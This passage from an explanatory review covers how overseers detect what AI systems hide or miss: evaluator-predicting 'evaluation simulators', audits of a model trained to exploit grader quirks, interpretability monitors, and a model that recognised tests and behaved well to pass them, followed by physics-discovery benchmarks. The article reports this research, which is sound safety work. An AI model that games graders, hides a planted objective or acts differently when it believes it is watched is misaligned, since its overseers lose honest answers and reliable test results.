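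One robot, a one-legged hopper, often fell before any detector fired. When the error grew by 0.05 per step, the hopper fell after 25 steps on average, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. The hopper was an extreme case, since it fell in about half of all runs even with almost no added error. Two sturdier robots did not have this problem. Hong recommends monitoring such agents from outside, but an outside monitor would also have to react within those 25 steps.

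Hong also found that no detector noticed an error that rose and fell in a regular cycle, but this doesn't show that such errors are fundamentally invisible to this kind of monitoring, as he concludes. He argues that the positive and negative parts cancel out, but one of his detectors judged each prediction error separately, so nothing could cancel. The cyclical errors were also much smaller than the growing errors he compared them with. An error that grows by 0.01 per step reaches 7 by the end of a run, whereas the cyclical error at the same setting never exceeds 0.01. Even at the strongest setting, the cyclical error never exceeded 0.5, and a larger one might have set off a detector.

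### When the AI knows more than its overseers

An AI system can also represent something that its overseers do not. This creates the problem of training a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its trainers cannot check. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in 2021.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), "latent" means latent for the people asking. The paper gives the example of a drone that sends its operator everything it senses, including laser measurements of distance. The drone can interpret the laser data but the operator can't, so the shape of an object ahead may be obvious to the drone but not to the operator.

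Friedl and colleagues represent the situation as a diagram of causes and effects that includes the AI's answer and the reward it earns. The reward can depend only on what the trainers observe, so they cannot directly reward a correct answer about a latent variable. They also distinguish truth from honesty. If the AI is asked about a variable *Y* and answers *y*, the answer is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if *y* is the AI's own best guess, so that for every other possible answer *y′*

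P(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the AI observes)

where P is the AI's own probability. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman gives an honest answer that is false.

Rewarding an AI for true answers to questions its trainers can check may not make it honest. Trainers might hope it would, because the best guess of a capable enough AI with enough information is always true, so honesty and truthfulness coincide. Friedl and colleagues show why this can fail, using the example of an AI that learns to judge whether computer programs are correct. An engineer labels all the training examples correctly. Later, the AI has to judge programs with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find.

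| Program | AI's own belief | Engineer's verdict | Honest answer | Answer that predicts the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: works | Correct | Correct | "Correct" | "Correct" |
| Training: has an obvious flaw | Faulty | Faulty | "Faulty" | "Faulty" |
| Later: has a subtle flaw | 90% likely to be faulty | Correct | "Faulty" | "Correct" |

Both ways of answering earn full marks in training. Friedl and colleagues call an AI an evaluation simulator if it answers as in the last column. Predicting the engineer is another rule that fits all its training examples, so the AI need not be trying to deceive anyone.

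They prove two results. The first concerns evaluators whose mistakes an AI can learn to predict. Suppose the engineer always misses errors in how programs handle time zones. An honest AI would lose marks on those programs and an evaluation simulator would not, so any AI that maximises its marks is an evaluation simulator. Random slips are less harmful because the AI cannot learn to copy them.

The second is the impossibility theorem. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method is indifferent between all agents that do equally well in training. Then the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent, because both behave optimally in training. More examples of the same kind would not help, because both agents would do equally well on those too.

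### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but not how likely this is. Real training methods might favour one rule over another, since some rules are easier for a network to learn. An evaluation simulator has to judge the program and also predict what the engineer would notice, and this extra step might make honesty easier to learn. But a model trained on a great deal of human writing may already be good at predicting what people notice. The proof does not settle which effect is stronger.

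Trainers could also improve the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues point out that Neptune was latent for every astronomer until Galle looked through a telescope, and better tools could likewise let an engineer find subtler flaws. The theorem does not apply to an evaluator that never makes mistakes, but the researchers doubt that people will ever be able to observe everything they want to ask about. Trainers could also choose between agents by examining their internal workings as well as their answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this but do not offer a solution.

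Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its trainers share the same list of variables, so the trainers can always name what they want to know. The engineer, for example, can't see the flaw but knows what a flaw is. The problem may be harder in practice. If an AI used a concept that its trainers lacked, they would not know to ask about it, and an honest AI that only answered questions might never mention it. Friedl and colleagues leave that case to future work.

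### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test whether auditors are able to discover a model's hidden objective by planting one and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit quirks of the automated graders used in training, including invented quirks such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model. The three teams that could examine its internals and training data found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it.

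Auditing a model is much easier with access to its training data, because auditors can search the data for whatever might have taught the model a suspicious habit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents as auditors of a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that could read a translation of the model's internal activity did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the training data.

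Other tests have been less encouraging. A summary from MATS, a research training programme, describes Diff Mining, a 2026 method that compares a model before and after further training and picks out the words that best reflect the difference. When researchers planted biases in models, the method found more than a third of them without hints about what to look for, so it could have missed well over half.

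Such tests are valuable because they show how often a method misses something, which an audit of an ordinary model cannot. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who thinks that examining a model's internals can demonstrate misalignment but that "failure to do so tells us little". The white cars example has the same asymmetry. If we know how often an audit misses hidden objectives, we can calculate how much a clean result should reduce our suspicion. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 14 per cent if the audit finds a third of hidden objectives, and to about 2 per cent if it finds nine in ten.

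These figures carry over to real models only if real hidden objectives are about as easy to find as planted ones. Researchers usually plant an objective quickly, and one that developed gradually over a long training run might leave fainter traces. Auditors who expect a planted objective may also look harder than they otherwise would. To measure false alarms, researchers would have to include some models with nothing planted.

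### Reading concepts that nobody asked about

Looking inside a model can change the result of an ordinary test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero because the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that represented being tested. When they subtracted this pattern, the rate rose to about 8 per cent, which may still be too low because the subtraction only partly removed the effect.

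In that case, the researchers already suspected that the model could recognise tests, so they knew which concept to look for. Finding a concept that nobody suspects requires a more open-ended method. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed are an attempt at one. They use two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study:

1. The first receives a list of numbers that records the model's internal activity at one moment, and writes a description of it in ordinary language.
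2. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
3. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

A description earns a reward only if it carries information about the numbers, and nobody has to specify in advance what it should be about. Some descriptions included a user's gender or occupation, which the model had inferred from context. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with other methods.

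Those checks matter because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being accurate or easy to understand. The two models could in principle develop a private code, in which a phrase helps with the reconstruction but doesn't mean what a reader would think it means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative as training went on, which suggests that this doesn't usually happen, but an individual description could still be wrong.

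Developers need such tools more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The team says it has shifted away from trying to understand neural networks completely. Translating internal activity into text has proved more tractable, and Anthropic now uses monitors based on it, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

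Translation into ordinary language also favours concepts that people already have words for. If a model used a concept with no human name, the description might replace it with the nearest familiar one, just as the robot interpreted a push away from someone's body as a request to lower the cup. The second language model provides a possible check, because part of the residual, the difference between the original numbers and its reconstruction, may come from something the description left out. Researchers could look for moments when this residual is unusually large or keeps the same pattern, then change that part of the model's activity and see how the model's behaviour changes.

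## Language models in simulated worlds with altered laws

Researchers can plant a law that a language model doesn't know, as well as a hidden objective. They put the model in a simulated world where physics works differently, let it experiment, and compare its conclusions with the rules they wrote. The model can put almost any law into words, so these experiments test whether it notices that it needs a new one and thinks of the right one.

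### A room with one law changed

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongChang, a test set in a simulated room with a few coloured balls and boxes. A model can push, throw, hold and release the objects, wait to see what happens, and build instruments such as pendulums. One of the 15 scenes follows ordinary physics, and each of the other 14 changes a single law. In one scene heavier objects fall more slowly, and in another, balls swap colours when they touch. The models got no task and no hint that anything was unusual. The prompt began "Explore freely and report what you learn", and the models could stop at any time within 100 turns.

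Another language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, judged the reports. A report counted as a discovery only if it stated the law correctly, including which objects the law affected and when, and the model's experiments supported every claim.

| Model | Law correct (% of runs) | Claims supported (%) | Both (%) | Ordinary-scene reports rejected, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 19.0 | 97.6 | 16.7 | 0 |
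| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

GPT-6-Astra made a discovery in 7 of its 42 runs on the altered scenes, and the other models made none. But Claude Opus 5 stated the law correctly almost as often, and scored zero only because none of its reports passed the evidence check. The judge that gave the two OpenAI models the highest marks for evidence was also made by OpenAI, so the comparison is worth repeating with a different judge.

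In one scene, two models saw the same anomaly, but only one investigated it. A steady force pushes the red ball north, but any push or throw switches the force off for ten seconds. GPT-6-Astra was holding the blue ball, ready for a collision test, when the red ball started to move by itself. It postponed the test, measured how long the red ball took to restart, and found that pushing the blue ball also delayed the restart. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its planned tests. GPT-6-Astra succeeded despite a wrong first guess, having initially taken the ball's stopping as evidence that no lasting force acted on it.

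Yang and colleagues then told GPT-6-Astra that the room might contain unusual laws, asked it to find and verify any, and gave it a clue for each scene. Its discovery rate rose to 28.6 per cent, and it used fewer turns, so some of its earlier failures must have come from not looking in the right place. It still failed in most runs, usually because it found only part of the law. In one scene without a clue, for example, it showed that the red balls it had tested attracted each other, but not how the attraction changed with distance. The model received the warning and the clue together, so the experiment doesn't show which helped.

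Raising the turn limit from 100 to 500 made no useful difference, because GPT-6-Astra stopped after about 40 turns either way. Removing its ability to build instruments cut its discovery rate to 4.8 per cent. It made no discoveries in three harder scenes. In one of these, the force on the red ball also switched off whenever the blue ball was inside a marked square. GPT-6-Astra saw the red ball drift north but did not connect this to the blue ball's position.

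The ordinary scene tests for false alarms, because a model that reported an altered law in every scene would sometimes be right. The judge rejected 36.1 per cent of the reports on this scene because they claimed an altered law or gave an unsupported explanation of normal behaviour. For example, DeepSeek-Flash reported that a grey tile had less friction because a ball travelled further on it after an equal push. But the ball was already moving before each push, so a different starting speed could explain the extra distance.

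### A good fit with something missing

A model can also notice a discrepancy and remove it in the wrong way. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, May 2026) tests models in 22 simulated worlds of moving particles, with a prompt warning that the laws of physics may differ from our own. In each world, a model gets up to 16 rounds of experiments, then submits a law as computer code and an explanation in words. A model passes only if its code predicts new trajectories with a scaled error below 10 per cent and its explanation scores at least nine out of ten.

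Each model had five attempts at every world. Claude Opus 4.7 passed half of the worlds at least once, and GPT-5.5 passed 36 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi-K2.5 each passed two worlds, while GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-235B each passed one. Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b passed none. Even the best models failed when they had to infer hidden kinds of particle, invisible particles or an extra dimension.

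One world contains 20 visible particles and 10 invisible ones that imitate dark matter. The language model can release five probes and watch how they move. Neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 ever proposed hidden particles. Claude Opus 4.7 instead gave the visible particles a stronger pull in its explanation. In one run, it measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could explain and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion. GPT-5.5 sometimes added a smooth pull towards the centre.

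A smooth pull can stand in for hidden matter surprisingly well. In this two-dimensional world, the pull of a mass falls off as 1/r. If hidden mass were spread evenly over a disc, the amount within radius *r* would grow as r², and its total pull would be proportional to

r² × (1/r) = r

A spring that pulls every probe towards the centre with force *kr* has exactly the same effect. Adjusting *k* alone could therefore remove the residual without adding hidden particles to the law. In the one run of this kind that Wiemann and colleagues publish in full, the law's predictions were still poor, so checking them would have exposed the gap.

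In another world, Qwen3.5-397B submitted a wrong law that predicted almost perfectly. The law was an inverse-square force with one adjustable strength, but the true force weakens more slowly with distance, and the model's explanation scored five out of ten. This can happen when the tests cover a narrow range of distances. For example, if the true force falls as 1/r^1.5 and every test takes place at distances between 4 and 5, an inverse-square law with the right strength is never more than about 6 per cent out. At a distance of 50, the same law is too weak by a factor of more than three.

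GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions overall, but its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds of experiments, while Claude Opus 4.7's kept improving. Wiemann and colleagues think that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it. They also used Claude Opus 4.7 to classify 50 failed runs by the two models. In 15, the main problem was that the model had not considered the right kind of law. Other runs failed because of faulty code or poorly chosen experiments, which are not blind spots.

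### Measuring the hidden variables

*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tests models outside the range of the experiments used to build them, where a wrong law is easier to expose. The AI must supply the trial form of each model, which physicists call an ansatz. Each of the 80 worlds is a simulated system, such as two populations competing for food. The AI chooses experiments within a limited budget and writes equations, and a separate program fits their coefficients. The equations must predict what happens from unfamiliar starting conditions, under interventions and over much longer runs.

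GPT-6 Astra solved 48 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. Muse Spark 1.3, Grok 4.6, Qwen 3.8 Max, GLM 5.3, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 each solved between 17 and 24.

Many worlds contain latent variables, such as a food supply that no instrument records. The AI could pay to read one of these variables at a single moment, and could learn how many there were by asking for them in turn. Knowing the number was evidently not enough to solve a world. On 18 such worlds, 69 of 162 final models had the right number of latent variables, but only 8 of those 69 solved the world, compared with 11 of the other 93.

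Ji and colleagues then gave the same 18 worlds, with every latent variable recorded throughout, to four of the models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Worlds | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 18 worlds with latent variables hidden | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| The same worlds with every latent variable recorded | 17 of 72 (24%) |
| Comparable worlds with no latent variables | 45 of 60 (75%) |

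Recording the hidden variables doubled the success rate but closed only about a fifth of the gap between these worlds and those with nothing hidden. The AI still had to work out how the variables affected one another. In a network of 12 connected parts, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek both found all 16 connections. GPT-6 Astra modelled the effects as levelling off and solved the world, while DeepSeek assumed they were proportional and had an error about ten times as large.

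Few of the failures were due to a lack of data. Ji and colleagues took the equations that GPT-6 Astra had used to solve a world and fitted them to the experiments that other models had run before failing. The equations passed in 193 of 210 cases. When they fitted the failed models' equations to GPT-6 Astra's experiments, only 11 of 197 passed.

In worlds without randomness, 321 final models ran properly but failed the hidden tests, and about half had fitted their own data closely, leaving no large residuals to indicate a problem. DeepSeek revised one of its population models and reduced its error on the data it had collected by 76 per cent. On the hidden tests, the error rose from 0.29 to 126, because the new equations let a population grow without limit under conditions that DeepSeek had never tried. Monitoring prediction errors during the experiments would not have caught this. DeepSeek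 needed to try conditions where its equations were likely to fail.

A model can pass the hidden tests without correctly representing what was hidden. Of the 230 final models that passed, 25 had the wrong number of latent variables.

Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come after a model detects a gap. GPT-6-Astra usually failed in LongChang even with a clue, and about three quarters of attempts at the 18 Unsatz worlds failed even when every latent variable was recorded. The imitation dark matter is an exception, because the two leading models never suggested that anything was hidden.

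### Leaps without an error to correct

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models are good at induction (finding patterns in data) and increasingly good at deduction (working out what follows from given assumptions), but lack a mechanism for abduction (inventing a new explanation for something surprising). His main example is general relativity. When Einstein began work, Newton's theory fitted almost every observation, and astronomers had explained away the anomaly in Mercury's orbit with an unseen planet, so a system that learned by reducing its errors would have had almost no errors to reduce.

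The mathematics of training shows what he means. Suppose a system has one adjustable number θ and learns by reducing the square of its residual *r*. Each step changes θ by

Δθ = −2ηr × (dr/dθ)

where η sets the size of the step. If *r* is zero, θ does not change, however wrong the theory is about things nobody has measured. If *r* is small but not zero, training can still only select among the theories that some value of θ can express.

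Zahavy believes that Einstein overcame this by imagining what a person falling from a roof would feel. Zahavy proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds where they can carry out such thought experiments by acting.

His argument conflates two kinds of error. Training reduces a language model's errors on text and other tasks, not the errors of any theory it later considers. GPT-6-Astra revised its explanation of the red ball in writing, without further training. A model could therefore still propose an alternative to Newton's theory if the theory's residual error were small, although it would have less reason to look for one.

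Besides a residual, a conflict with another theory can also be a sign that a theory is wrong. Newton's gravity acted instantly across space, which conflicted with newer theories in which influences travel through fields. Zahavy accepts that an AI could find a contradiction like this in the scientific literature, but rightly says that finding it is different from finding the right way to resolve it. The Unsatz results illustrate how large that difference can be.

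The test results are hard to reconcile with his claim that language models are structurally incapable of abduction, since working out why a ball restarts by itself is a small example of inventing an explanation for a surprise. The models have also improved quickly. In DiscoverPhysics, GPT-5.4 passed one of 22 worlds and its successor, GPT-5.5, passed eight, so a score of zero for one generation is weak evidence about what the next will be able to do. Wiemann and colleagues used the default reasoning settings for their two best models and describe the scores as a lower bound.

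Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) tested a narrower ability in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*: whether a model can abandon its natural answer when the rules exclude it. In a simple puzzle of this kind, a process has one possible input, one possible output and an unseen middle stage. The natural guess is that the middle stage also contains one item. But suppose an operation rearranges the middle stage, keeps the item reached from the input in place, and undoes itself when repeated. If the middle stage can contain at most three items, the only solution is to add two items that the puzzle doesn't mention and have them swap places.

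Without the extra rules, three of the 14 models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials. With the rules, the same three found the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials. Shi and colleagues point out that they gave the models the rules and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had to find both himself.

None of these tests settles Zahavy's central claim, because every altered world contains an error for a model to find. The tests also leave out much of what scientists rely on, such as colleagues, a literature and years of work, so a single model's low score in a short session is weak evidence about what a longer effort could achieve. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes the limit as open to debate, since laboratory experiments have confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses generated by the AI system Co-Scientist.

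Others accept that something is missing but disagree about what. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, cite two replies that question whether abduction needs a real or simulated body. Balani and Panda themselves think a system must suffer some physical consequence of its errors before it will revise its basic assumptions.

### Prompting for what is missing

A prompt can make a model consider what it might be missing, at least for kinds of omission that someone has already thought of. *The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) examines gaps in what an AI assistant knows about its user. For example, someone who asks for help training for a marathon may not mention a heart condition, and the assistant can ask about it only if it considers that the user might have one.

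Litvak and Liu added a list to the prompt covering six areas of the user's life: health, time pressures, practical consequences, personal history, other roles and feelings. They marked each area as unknown unless the assistant had information about it. They tested five models on 30 requests for advice from 10 invented people and used a language model to score the answers.

| Model | Missing facts raised per answer, without and with the list | Harmful advice, without and with the list |
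|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.6 → 5.8 | 4.7% → 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8 → 3.5 | 19.0% → 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.0 → 4.2 | 16.3% → 2.0% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 2.0 → 4.2 | 17.0% → 8.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.8 → 4.8 | 14.3% → 10.3% |

Qwen3-235B raised many more missing facts but improved much less on harmful advice, so asking a question does not guarantee a safer answer.

When the assistants had facts about the user but not the list, all five pointed out fewer missing facts than they had with no information at all. The proportion of answers containing invented facts also rose, from at most 1 per cent to between 3.7 and 11.7 per cent. Adding the list reduced it to between 1.7 and 4 per cent. In one example, a 67-year-old in remission from prostate cancer asked for a letter refusing all recommended vaccines. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the letter when it had only his history, but first asked what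 his oncologist had said when it also had the list.

The list cannot prompt a question about an area it leaves out. Litvak and Liu wrote both the six areas and the answer key for the tests, so the results do not show how much the list would miss with real users.

*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that guesses what its model is missing and then checks. If someone asks for a heated chicken burger but the robot's model of the house contains no burger, a language model generates guesses, such as that there may be a burger in the fridge and that it may be chicken. It also generates a way to test each guess, such as opening the fridge or picking up the burger and looking at it. The planning program marks the guesses as unknown and adds a large penalty to any action that relies on an unchecked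 one, so plans that check first usually rank higher. If a check fails, the language model generates new guesses and the robot plans again.

In one demonstration, a robot had to set a microwave to 40 seconds without knowing what its buttons did. It guessed that a press would add ten seconds, saw that the press added five, and corrected its plan. In simulations and in a real home, robots that treated guesses as uncertain succeeded more often than those that treated them as facts. In the simulations, robots that made no guesses failed consistently. These experiments used GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025.

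The robot knows to look for a burger because the person asked for one. Xiao and colleagues assume that the instruction names every kind of object and property missing from the robot's model, so the method would not lead the robot to consider an unmentioned wet floor. They suggest also using failed actions to work out what might be missing. If the robot slipped on its way to the fridge even though all its guesses about the burger were right, it would have a reason to add something new to its model.
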